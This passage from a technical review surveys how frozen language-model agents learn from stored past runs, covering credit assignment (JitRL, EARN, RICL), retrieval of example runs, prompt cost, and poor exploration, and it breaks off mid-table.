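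Li and colleagues give no error ranges, so the smallest of these differences could easily be chance. Still, the pattern fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models make little use of rewards printed beside old runs. Good estimates don't help much if the model has to read and act on them. Li and colleagues similarly argue that models often overlook evidence in a long prompt or fail to follow it. Changing the scores avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to interpret the evidence.

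The result is mixed for a best-run buffer. It suggests that a simple prompt memory can capture much of the benefit, at least on these two sites, but that better records alone won't close the gap.

### A test by another group

*Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared JitRL with a filled prompt on a newer model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights. The tests used five text adventure games, five ScienceWorld tasks and Crafter, a survival game with images. Each was run with three limits on the number of attempts, giving 33 comparisons. By average score over the last four attempts, JitRL won 21, tied two and lost ten.

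Some of JitRL's losses were large. On a ScienceWorld task about powering an electrical component, the filled prompt scored 57 to 58 points, while JitRL scored between 23 and 36. On a melting-point task, the filled prompt scored a perfect 100 every time, and JitRL scored 77 to 85. Choosing each action from noisy estimates can apparently lower the score when plain records already lead to a good solution.

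JitRL also rarely repeated its successes. In the text games with 50 attempts of 50 steps, it matched its own best score in 5% of the last four attempts, compared with 35% for the filled prompt. JitRL samples every action from the adjusted probabilities, so it has many chances to leave a good path during a long run, whereas a complete record in the prompt at least shows the model the whole path.

Sun and colleagues combine the two approaches in their method, EARN. Whenever the game's score rises, the program credits the actions that led up to the increase, giving later actions more credit. It gives less credit if the agent has already reached that score several times. In the last four attempts, the program replays the best stored sequence of actions directly, as long as each situation matches the record. In the test above, EARN matched its own best score in all four of these attempts.

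The measure favours EARN because it covers exactly the attempts in which EARN replays old actions. But credit seems to matter too. In one game, removing either replay or the credit for score increases lowered EARN's score from 20.8 to 12.0. EARN needs no judge because these games award points along the way. In the shoe purchase, it would have little evidence of which steps helped until the agent first succeeded.

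### How often a judge misplaces credit

Li and colleagues name the judge as a weakness of their method, since wrong scores lead to wrong advantages. They don't measure how often its scores are wrong, but two other experiments give some idea.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave judges 311 runs of a text game. Each run had 30 steps, and researchers had caused an error at one of them. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. These rates are well above the roughly 3% expected from guessing, but each judge still picked the wrong step in more than 40% of runs.

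In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The agents used search engines, files and other tools. Two people working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps. Three language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1%, even though the people could see some of the models' labels while they worked. Models were too generous overall and had trouble telling harmless exploration from real errors. JitRL's judge rates how useful each step was, rather than whether it was correct.

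A judge that is generous to every action does little harm in JitRL. If it adds a point to every score, Q and V rise together and the advantage stays about the same. Mistaking exploration for error is more serious because it lowers the value of particular actions. Averaging ten triples won't help if the judge makes the same mistake in all ten.

Li and colleagues list two further limits. JitRL can't discover an action that the base model would never propose, since the actions it adds from memory are ones the model also proposed earlier. It also retrieves situations by comparing text, which works badly when the important pattern is hard to put into words, such as the position of pieces on a chessboard.

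### Estimating credit from a change of mind

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes RICL, a method that gets the advantage from a judge's written feedback instead of a numerical score. For each step of a finished run, the judge, a language model, reads everything that happened afterwards and writes feedback about that step. The program then puts the feedback in the acting model's prompt, returns to the same situation and measures how the probability of each action has changed.

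The calculation is JitRL's update rule in reverse. JitRL starts with the advantages and computes new probabilities. RICL starts with the old and new probabilities and works out which advantages would explain the change:

A(s, a) = (1/β) × [log π(a | s, f) − log π(a | s)] + constant

where f is the feedback. Suppose that the feedback at step 12 is "narrow the results by size before choosing a pair". The probability of setting the filter rises from 40% to 80%, the history page falls from 20% to 15%, and ordering the first pair falls from 40% to 5%. With β set to 1, the advantages are 0.69, −0.29 and −2.08, plus the same constant for each. RICL repeats this for several runs and takes the average.

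The paper proves that for any two policies, the log ratio is a correct advantage under some reward. This guarantee is weak because that reward may differ from the task's reward. Bad feedback also changes the probabilities, and the formula converts that change into an advantage too. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether RICL assigns credit correctly.

One experiment used a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The corridor was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the true advantage of every action. RICL needed about ten runs to estimate these advantages as accurately as ordinary averages of returns did with about 1,000. A language model has already learned that keys open doors, so the difference would probably be much smaller in a task with arbitrary rules, such as the shop that rewards a visit to its history page.

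Asking a judge directly also had a weakness in the corridor. When the researchers asked a model to name the most important moment in each of 1,000 runs, it picked only the moment when the agent took the key. RICL also found some of the earlier steps where the agent had to decide to walk towards the key, which mattered because this agent often got them wrong. An advantage depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, and a judge that looks only at the run can miss this.

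A second experiment compared two uses of the same kind of feedback over 1,000 runs in BabyAI, a small grid world with tasks such as "go to the red ball". When the acting model used feedback in the situations it was written about, it chose the expert's action 7.2% more often than when it used the feedback in a different run. Feedback from one run therefore loses some of its value in the next, even in the same simple world. The same kind of loss applies to any prompt memory that shows a model old experience in a new situation.

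The remaining experiments train the acting model's weights on the estimated advantages, so they don't show what a frozen model could do with those estimates. The trained model, with 3 billion weights, needed about a tenth as many steps as PPO with a language model of the same size, and less than a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. It still learned when researchers deliberately made 30% of the feedback wrong.

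The researchers also compared it with a method that weights every action by the reward of its whole run, which is close to success conditioning. That method performed comparably only on the task where the untrained model succeeded 25% of the time, and did poorly on three harder ones. Assigning credit to single steps seems to help a great deal when successes are rare.

RICL is hard to use on a real website. It needs separate feedback for every step, access to the model's probabilities, and a complete list of possible actions to compute the constant. BabyAI has six actions, but a web page may have hundreds of links and a search box that accepts any text.

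### An earlier table of values

The idea of keeping values outside a frozen language model is several years old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent called REMEMBERER, which stores a table of tasks, situations, actions and Q values. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that updates an action's value from the reward and the value of the best action recorded in the next situation:

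new estimate = r + γ × max Q(next situation, a)

The program averages these estimates over repeated visits. For short tasks, it uses all the rewards up to the end of the run instead. The values come from the environment's rewards, so the program needs no judge. When a similar situation comes up, the program shows the model "encouraged" actions with high values and "discouraged" actions with low ones.

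After practising on ten tasks, REMEMBERER succeeded on 39% of test tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop. The same model with fixed examples succeeded on 29%, and ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, succeeded on 36%. On WikiHow, a set of tasks about finding pages in an app, REMEMBERER succeeded on 93% and the model with fixed examples on 90%. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5. The test sets had only 100 and 70 tasks, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

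Removing the discouraged actions lowered success on WikiHow from 93% to 81%, which is worse than with no memory. The difference is about eight tasks in one experiment, but it is direct evidence that a model can use records of what went wrong. More recent systems such as *MemRL* (2026) and *MemQ* (2026) attach a value to each whole memory and use it to decide what to retrieve.

### What a best-run buffer saves and gives up

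The main advantage of a best-run buffer is that it has fewer parts that can go wrong. It needs no judge, no rule for when two situations count as the same, and no access to a model's probabilities. It doesn't save much money, however. The web experiments of Li and colleagues cost $200 with no memory, $230 with a filled prompt and $290 with JitRL. A short buffer might cost a little less than the filled prompt.

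But a buffer of successful runs discards the correct steps in failed runs and includes the incorrect steps in successful runs as examples. In the runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the kind of task, and between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect.

The buffer also no longer provides a way to compare actions taken in the same situation. Once it is full of successful shoe purchases, JitRL's averages would give every action in it, from using the size filter to opening the history page, an advantage of zero. The only remaining evidence of an action's value is how often it appears, and with three or five records, that frequency is often a coincidence.

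## Choosing which past runs to show

The best-run buffer described so far ranks its runs by score alone. The third premise was that new situations resemble the stored ones. When the tasks vary, whether that holds depends on which runs the harness shows. A store of a thousand runs may contain a close match that isn't among the five highest-scoring runs.

### Three rules that pick different runs

A harness can choose old runs by their return, by how closely they match the current task or step, or by how well the agent did when those runs were in its prompt. Suppose the agent has to buy a hiking jacket in size M, and the prompt has room for one old run. To tell successful runs apart, the checker now subtracts 0.01 from a run's return for every step. The figures are invented.

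| Stored run | Return | Similarity to the new task | Success rate when shown before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a gift card in 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Bought a rain jacket in 40 steps, after guessing the size | 0.60 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Bought running shoes in 30 steps, using the size filter | 0.70 | 0.6 | 80% |

The gift card run has the highest return, but gift cards don't come in sizes, so it doesn't show how to choose one. The rain jacket run is the closest match, but its size was a lucky guess, and a model that copies it will guess again and may get it wrong. The running shoes run has the greatest measured benefit because it uses the size filter, which also works for jackets. However, the harness can measure this benefit only after showing each run several times, so it has no measurement for a run that has just finished.

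### A growing store of successes

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, by Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), starts with the closest match and then adds measured benefit. The agent, based on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, practised on three sets of tasks: ALFWorld, the game of household chores; InterCode-SQL, where it queries a database to answer a question; and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones. The only reward was a 1 or a 0 at the end. For each task, the program works as follows:

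1. The harness finds stored runs with similar goals, and the model uses them as examples to write a plan. (The two sets with short tasks skip this step.)
2. Before each action, the model writes down its reasoning. The harness then looks for runs whose goal, plan and reasoning are close to the current ones.
3. From each of the closest runs, the harness cuts out up to five steps around the most similar moment and puts them in the prompt. It shows six of these excerpts in ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL, and ten in Wordcraft.
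4. The model chooses an action, and the program returns to step 2 until the task ends.
5. If the agent succeeded, the harness adds the whole run to the store. If it failed, the harness discards the run.

The harness compares texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Only runs with a return of 1 enter the store, so the harness chooses among them by similarity alone.

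Sarukkai and colleagues leave out failures because somebody would first have to separate the good parts from the bad, which is the credit-assignment problem.

The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over five repeats. The margins of error are between 1 and 3 percentage points.

| Contents of the store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few human-written runs | 73% | 75% | 55% |
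| Plus all the agent's own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best of several parallel stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Examples scored by later success | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both refinements | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Simple accumulation gave most of the improvement on ALFWorld. The prompt held six examples both before and after, so the gain must come from having better ones to choose from. ALFWorld has six kinds of task, and the original store held only three human-written runs of each, so at least three of the examples in every prompt showed a different kind of task from the one the agent was attempting. After a few hundred successes, all six could show the same kind.

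The benefit came early, with the agent reaching 84% on ALFWorld after 100 practice tasks and 89% after 3,500. The larger GPT-4o reached 88% with only the human-written runs. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate on their conference poster that using the small model with a memory instead of the large one would save over $500,000 per million tasks.

### Giving credit to memories

Repeating the experiment with identical settings produced stores of different quality, partly because an early run serves as an example for many later ones. In the first refinement, five agents therefore build separate stores from the same practice tasks. After 10 tasks, and again each time the total doubles, the harness replaces the store that has the lowest recent success rate with a copy of the best one.

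The second refinement scores each stored run τ by what happened when the harness used it:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Both sums cover the later tasks in which the harness retrieved τ. Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the harness retrieved τ during that task. A run retrieved in fewer than three later tasks gets the average success rate as its Q. For each practice task, the harness gathers the successful runs from all five stores and keeps the one with the highest Q.

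This formula assigns credit to memories, although the best-run buffer was supposed to assign it to actions. A high Q means that later purchases went well when a certain shoe purchase was in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the size filter or the history page was responsible. Q can still be enough to make a better choice of runs. Sarukkai and colleagues point out that some runs succeed despite bad decisions. If copying those decisions makes later tasks fail, Q falls and the harness drops the run, even though nobody has identified the bad step.

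The score Q repeats some errors of crude credit assignment. All six examples in a prompt get the same credit for a task's outcome, just as all 40 steps of a run can get the same final reward. Long failures also count for more than quick successes. If the harness retrieves a run 10 times in a short task that succeeds and 30 times in a long one that fails, Q is 10/40, or 0.25, even though half the tasks succeeded. Q also has no baseline, so a run that mostly appears in easy tasks looks better than it is. Comparing only runs of the same practice task reduces this problem, because the harness will tend to retrieve those runs for similar tasks later.

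Scoring the examples helped most on Wordcraft, where it added 8 points over simple accumulation. The parallel stores added 2 points on ALFWorld, which is within the margin of error, and nothing elsewhere. Some of the gain from scoring may come from wider coverage, because the final store includes every practice task that any of the five agents solved. Sarukkai and colleagues also built a store with the same coverage from the lowest-scoring success for each task. The highest-scoring successes did better at every store size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only in smaller stores on InterCode-SQL. So Q contains useful information, but it needs a lot of data. After only 100 practice tasks on ALFWorld, the agent with both refinements scored 81%, below the 84% from simple accumulation.

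Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the final stores of past runs gave 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft. The prompt method scored within 5 points of fine-tuning on each benchmark and beat it on InterCode-SQL, so a frozen model could get most of the benefit of these runs from its prompt.

### Combining the match with measured benefit

*MemRL* uses both rules at once. The harness first discards memories that are too different from the task, then ranks the rest by

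score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

after putting similarity and Q on the same scale. After each task, it moves the Q of every memory it showed a little towards the reward. In a test of five values of λ, an equal mix worked best. With similarity alone, the agent stopped improving sooner, and with Q alone its results became erratic.

The next table shows success rates on held-out tasks after the researchers stopped updating the memory. BigCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the operating-system and database tasks come from a benchmark called Lifelong Agent Bench.

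| Tasks and model | No memory | Similarity only | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 83.6% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-4o | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| Operating system, GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| Database, GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

MemRL beat similarity-based retrieval by 2 to 3 points on all four sets. On three of them, retrieving by similarity alone already gave most of the gain. MemRL also stores model-written summaries of its experiences, so the learned values may not explain the whole difference.

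About 12% of the memories with the highest Q came from failed attempts. Some failures are apparently near misses that contain a useful procedure, and a best-run buffer would discard those runs. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats success as one of several signs of a good memory, along with the memory's age, how much it repeats other memories, and how useful it has been in later tasks.

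### How much a close match adds

Even a randomly chosen successful run can help a great deal. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, by Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), tested this in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, including email, payments and shopping. GPT-4o first solved 141 practice tasks, and the harness used those runs as examples for 168 new ones.

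| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| One fixed run written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| One random run by the agent | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| The most similar run | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| The two most similar runs | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Two runs chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% |

Showing a random past run gives about four-fifths of the improvement from showing the most similar one. The random run presumably shows the model how to log in, look up a command and report an answer, which nearly every task requires. The closer match matters more for consistency, since it raises the share of tasks solved in repeated attempts from 43.5% to 57.1%.

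Whether a second similar run helped depended on how the harness measured similarity. With the measure used in the table, it added nothing, perhaps because it demonstrated the same things as the first. With another measure, which compares texts word by word, it raised the share of tasks solved from 61.0% to 64.9%. Choosing the two runs as a set did slightly better still. For a task such as paying a friend for concert tickets mentioned in an email, this rule prefers one run with email and one with payments to two runs with payments. Ranking runs by return doesn't account for whether two of them are nearly identical.

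### The prompt budget

Every old run in the prompt costs money at every step, because the model reads the whole prompt each time it acts. If a task and a stored run both have n steps, and each step takes L tokens to record, the stored run adds

n × nL = n²L

tokens to the task. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the cost.

Gupta and colleagues report that each extra run added about 100,000 tokens per task. With 12 or 13 steps per task, this implies a run of about 8,000 tokens, or 650 per step. Web pages are longer. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena experiment in which the agent without a memory read roughly 120,000 to 145,000 tokens per task in at most 30 steps, so at least 4,000 per step. The table applies both per-step figures to the 40-step shoe purchase, at an assumed price of $1 per million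 tokens, and leaves room in the prompt for the agent's own 40 steps.

| | 650 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one run | 26,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens |
| Old runs that fit in 200,000 tokens | 6 | 0 |
| Old runs that fit in 1 million tokens | 37 | 5 |
| Added cost per call, for each old run | $0.026 | $0.16 |
| Added cost per task, for each old run | $1.04 | $6.40 |

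A buffer with ten records would make coincidental patterns much rarer, but it would add about $10 to each purchase at the lower figure. At the higher figure, it would not fit in the prompt. Providers often charge less for text that stays the same between calls, so a fixed set of runs at the start of the prompt can cost less. Adding more records can also hurt performance. When *MemRL* answered difficult exam questions on computer science, three memories in the prompt worked better than one or five.

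### Cutting runs into excerpts

The six five-step excerpts that Sarukkai and colleagues use contain 30 steps, so they take up less space than one complete shoe purchase, and they leave out most of the idle steps. But an excerpt can separate an action from its effect. Suppose that, in the shop where visiting the history page unlocks the sale price, the agent visited that page at step 3 and checked out at step 35. An excerpt from the checkout would show the sale price but not the visit that unlocked it.

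The harness might never retrieve the visit either. It retrieves old reasoning that resembles the agent's current reasoning, so an agent that hasn't thought of the history page is unlikely to be shown the visit. In ALFWorld, each excerpt comes with the old run's goal and plan, which may help if the plan mentions the crucial step. A complete run would include the visit whether or not the agent had thought of the page.

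Gupta and colleagues tested even shorter excerpts of one or two steps. They put these at the end of the prompt, where text tends to have the most influence, and replaced them after every step. The excerpts added almost nothing to the cost of inference and usually helped, though not as much as complete runs. When they were added to two well-chosen runs, the success rate stayed at 65.8%.

### Storing lessons instead of runs

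Another way to save space is a lesson memory, which stores advice a model has written from past runs instead of the runs themselves. In Contextual Experience Replay, the method of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o reads each finished run and writes two kinds of notes. One kind gives the addresses and purposes of useful web pages. The other gives reusable step-by-step instructions for skills, such as finding any forum by name. Before a new task, the model reads all the notes and selects up to five of each kind.

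The method raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 24.3% to 33.2% when the agent learned only from its own attempts, and to 36.7% when it also started with notes from human demonstrations. On VisualWebArena, a version with images, learning from its own attempts raised the rate from 26.2% to 31.9%. The notes increased the number of tokens read by only 6% to 17%. In AppWorld, by comparison, showing two complete runs instead of one raised the cost per task by 40%.

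Both kinds of notes helped on WebArena's forum tasks. The agent solved 22.8% without a memory, 33.3% with only the page descriptions, 35.1% with only the skills and 37.7% with both. Some of the improvement came from the web addresses, which let the agent go straight to a page. Many other kinds of task have no equivalent.

With lessons, credit assignment happens earlier, when the model writes them. A model writing a skill from a shoe purchase has to decide whether to include the visit to the history page. If it leaves the visit out, no later prompt can restore it. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often the lessons keep the right steps, but the quality of the source runs made some difference. Using only runs that a checker had confirmed as successful gave 33.5%, compared with 31.4% for successes and failures together.

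The model's ability also matters. On the GitLab tasks, the same method raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.4% to 37.2%, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B's only from 17.3% to 22.0%. Liu and colleagues found that the weaker model had more trouble writing well-formed skills and formatting its actions.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Most of these experiments are a weak test of the third premise. ALFWorld's official test uses new rooms and objects, but its tasks are of the same six kinds as the practice tasks. For example, an agent that has practised heating a potato may have to heat an egg. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are too close to the training tasks to show whether an agent can generalize. On the official test, adding similar past runs to the prompt raised the success rate of Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, from 29.9% to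 83.6%. Training its weights gave 94.1%.

Ferraz and colleagues therefore divided the kinds of task into an easy group for training and a hard group for testing. Models did substantially better on the hard group if their training had included practice in using retrieved runs. This suggests that models can learn to use old runs well and apply that skill to new kinds of task. But the harness still needed a few example runs of each new kind in its memory, and those came from a scripted expert. A best-run buffer has no examples of a new kind of task until the agent first succeeds at it without any.

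Past runs may help less when none of them closely matches the current task. AppWorld's harder test includes apps that appear in none of the stored runs. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, replacing the fixed human-written example with two well-chosen runs raised the agent's success rate by 15.2 points on the ordinary test, but by only 5.1 points on the harder one, from 33.6% to 38.7%. The harder tasks are also more complex, so unfamiliar apps may not explain the whole difference.

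*MemRL* found a similar limit with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on Humanity's Last Exam, whose very difficult questions come from many fields and have little in common. Over ten rounds, the model solved 60.6% of the questions at least once with memories from the whole collection, and 61.0% when it could learn only from its earlier attempts at the same question. In ALFWorld, where the tasks are similar, GPT-5-mini reached 98.1% with memories from all tasks and 93.0% with memories from the same task only.

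MemRL and MemQ both set a minimum similarity, and if no memory reaches it, the agent works without memories. This keeps irrelevant runs out of the prompt, but the agent gets no help from past runs on the tasks it knows least about.

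## How stored runs narrow the search and repeat mistakes

When a harness finds stored runs that suit the task, they influence what the agent does next, and the resulting run becomes a candidate for the store. The fourth premise was that repeating this process would keep producing better runs. But if the agent mostly copies the runs in its prompt, each new candidate will resemble the stored runs and repeat their mistakes.

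### How a buffer fills with near-copies

Suppose the checker again subtracts 0.01 for every step, so a successful shoe purchase in 40 steps scores 0.60. The shop has a "find my size" page that would shorten the purchase to 15 steps and raise the score to 0.85, but so far the agent has always used the search page. Without examples, it opens the size page in 4% of attempts. With five search-based successes in its prompt, that might fall to 0.2%. (Both rates are invented.) The agent would then take an average of 500 attempts to first try the size page, up from 25.

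Meanwhile, the agent makes small improvements. One run skips the history page and scores 0.62, and another also skips a needless look at the basket and scores 0.63. Each new run pushes the lowest-scoring record out of the buffer, even if that record was the only one that took a different route, so all five slots can end up holding versions of the same run.

An agent has to narrow its search eventually to benefit from what it has found, but it may narrow it too early. *CoEx* (2025) argues that example runs chosen for high reward push an agent towards repeating known actions, partly because models struggle to learn complicated exploratory behaviour from such examples. Storing failures as well may not help. Kwon and colleagues found that models also copy low-scoring runs, and they warn that a memory full of failures may lead to replay instead of exploration.

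### A classifier that kept giving the same answers

Adding a model's past answers to its prompt can make it less accurate. In an early experiment, first published in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Monea et al., 2024), Llama 3.1 8B had to sort 10,000 questions from bank customers into 77 categories without a list of the categories. After each answer, the harness marked it right or wrong and added the question, answer and verdict to the prompt. Accuracy on new questions fell from 17.2% to 10.4% because the model began putting almost every question into a few categories.

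Monea and colleagues attributed the low accuracy to the model's failure to explore and its difficulty learning from negative feedback. They changed the harness to store only correct answers and to draw a fresh random sample of them for each new question, including each answer with 10% probability. Accuracy rose to 66.0%, compared with 84.6% for a model given the correct category for every past question.

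A later version of the paper tests the two changes separately. The second set of questions in the table has 150 categories.

| Records available to the prompt | Bank questions, all records | Bank questions, random tenth | Second set, all records | Second set, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 18.4% | 45.8% | 17.0% | 58.2% |
| Right answers only | 64.8% | 66.0% | 83.6% | 81.4% |

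Random selection helped greatly when the memory included wrong answers, but made little difference on these two tasks when it held only right ones. This is encouraging for a best-run buffer, which also discards failures. But the version with all the right answers also got variety from a sampling temperature of 2.0, twice the usual setting. Its accuracy levelled off sooner at low temperatures, and it was unstable at high ones.

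Random selection also beat keeping all the right answers in eight of ten comparisons across five tasks and two small models. With Qwen2.5 72B, it did better on all five tasks and raised accuracy on the bank questions from 59.2% to 79.4%. With Google's Gemini, the two methods were about equal on versions of the tasks with meaningless category names.

Sorting questions is also an easier case than buying shoes, because customers keep asking about all 77 subjects, which gives the agent some variety. When an agent gets the same shopping task repeatedly, nothing in the task leads it to try a different approach.

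### Exploration by newer models

The models in that experiment are now old, but several later ones have the same weakness. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models up to GPT-5 three search problems with a fixed number of guesses. In the first, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. In the second, it explores a tree where some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start badly and end well. In the third, it sets 15 switches to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible, and most of the score depends on getting four particular switches right together.

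The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. For the hidden curve, the program makes 80% of its guesses at random points across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. They also split the 48 guesses into four independent searches of 12 and kept the best result. Scores in the table are shares of the maximum.

| Problem | Simple program | GPT-5, one search | GPT-5, four searches | GPT-5-nano, one search | GPT-5-nano, four searches |
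|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Tree | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The simple programs beat every model's single search on all three problems. In the failed searches the researchers examined, a small Qwen model clustered its guesses around a low peak, followed a poor branch to its end, or changed only a few switches at a time.

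The gains from splitting the search are the most relevant result for a best-run buffer. One long search could make the same 48 guesses as four short ones, so if splitting helps, something about the long search must be limiting the model. The obvious candidate is the growing record of its own guesses in the prompt. Replacing that record with periodic summaries also helped. With six summaries, the Qwen model's score on the hidden curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62. However, the summaries also listed unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so the shorter history may not explain the whole improvement.

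More reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. GPT-5-mini scored 0.77 on the hidden curve with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with medium reasoning. The full GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so its scores may understate what it can do.

Other experiments also found that models explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. Across 30 repeats, models typically picked a partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and kept it to the end. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) asked models to explore three text environments freely for 100 steps. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of what there was to find, but only 18.8% after training with GRPO to complete tasks. Weight training can therefore narrow an agent's search too, so narrow search alone is no reason to prefer it to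 a buffer.

The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may explore much better. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them.

### Random subsets and separate searches

The easiest way to restore variety is to ask for it in the prompt, as Song and colleagues and the tax planner's designers did. This works only if the model follows the instruction despite a page of examples that push it toward repetition.

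Showing a random subset of the stored runs varies the examples in the prompt. If the harness shows two of five stored purchases, chosen at random, each record is missing from 60% of the prompts. The agent therefore makes some attempts without seeing the run it usually follows. Random selection also allows a fair comparison between attempts with and without each record, which a fixed buffer never does. But the best run is also missing from 60% of the prompts, so average performance may fall while the search continues.

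Random selection is also expensive, because a prompt that changes every time can't reuse earlier computation. To save money, Monea and colleagues kept eight growing prompts, picked one at random for each question, and added each correct answer to each prompt with 10% probability. For Llama on the bank questions, this cut the tokens needing fresh computation from about 102 million to 539,000, with nearly the same accuracy.

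The eight-prompt method failed with Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model. One prompt became biased towards a single category, and the bias spread to the others until accuracy collapsed. This probably happened because a model that always gives the same answer is still sometimes right, and its correct answers all name the same category. Once those answers entered the shared supply, every prompt received more of them. Phi needed at least 32 prompts to learn reliably.

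Anyone who runs several buffers in parallel risks the same failure, because the buffers preserve variety only while they stay separate. When Sarukkai and colleagues replaced the worst of their five buffers with a copy of the best, they gained from the best buffer's success but lost whatever was different about the one they deleted.

Splitting a fixed number of attempts has a cost of its own, since each search gets less practice. Let q be the chance that one search with the full budget succeeds, and h the chance with half the budget. Two half-length searches are better when

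1 − (1 − h)² > q

Splitting a search into two halves helps if the full search succeeds 30% of the time and each half 20%, because at least one half then succeeds 36% of the time. It hurts if those chances are 90% and 60%, because at least one half then succeeds only 84% of the time. In both cases, halving the budget reduces a search's chance of success by a third. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that, when longer searches have diminishing returns of this kind, splitting helps only below a certain budget, where success is still unlikely. An agent is in that position early on in a hard task. Once it buys the right shoes nine times out of ten, a developer should probably merge the buffers.

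### Bonuses for untried actions

Another remedy adds a bonus to options with little evidence behind them. The standard rule, called UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the option with the highest value of

average score + c × √(log N / n)

where N is the total number of tries, n is the number of tries of this option, and c sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. In the delegation experiment, this rule usually settled on the better partner while occasionally checking the other.

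Suppose the agent has bought shoes through the search page 40 times, with an average score of 0.6, and through the size page twice, with an average of 0.5. With c at 0.5, the search page gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and the size page gets 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the agent uses the size page next. If the size page's average stayed at 0.5, the agent would try it about 14 more times before returning to the search page. At 40 model calls per purchase, the agent would spend about 560 calls on the lower-scoring page.

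The harness also has to count how often each option has been tried. This is easy with two partners or two starting pages, but hard with 40-step purchases, which rarely match each other. JitRL avoids part of the problem by giving its bonus to single actions in similar situations, but no bonus helps with an action the model never proposes.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) addresses that last difficulty. Raising the temperature often changes only the wording of an action. The paper's method has the model propose several complete actions, scores each by the probability the model assigned it, and samples from the list with an adjustable amount of randomness. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score in TextWorld, a set of text games, rose from 31.4% to 45.5%. The method requires several proposals at every step and access to the model's probabilities.

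Finally, the harness could keep the stored runs varied. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) trained models on good moves in board games and found that their moves lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several equally good moves for each position partly prevented this. The experiment changed the models' weights, so it is only an analogy, but the harness could similarly reserve slots for successful runs that take different routes. Some of those slots would hold lower-scoring runs, and the harness would again need a way to identify which differences matter.

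### When agents copy the mistakes

A run can succeed despite wrong steps. Fan and colleagues found error rates of 4% to 14% of steps in successful runs. At those rates, a successful 40-step run contains roughly two to six wrong steps, and a buffer of five such runs would show the model between 8 and 28 of them as examples to follow.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when agents learn from their own imperfect records. The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks from network traffic. Before each task, the harness retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their outputs.

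The researchers compared four rules for adding records. One kept the memory fixed, and another, "add all", stored every record. A coarse filter stored the records that a language model judged to be good, and a strict filter compared each output with the correct answer.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent accuracy | AgentDriver success | CIC-IoT accuracy |
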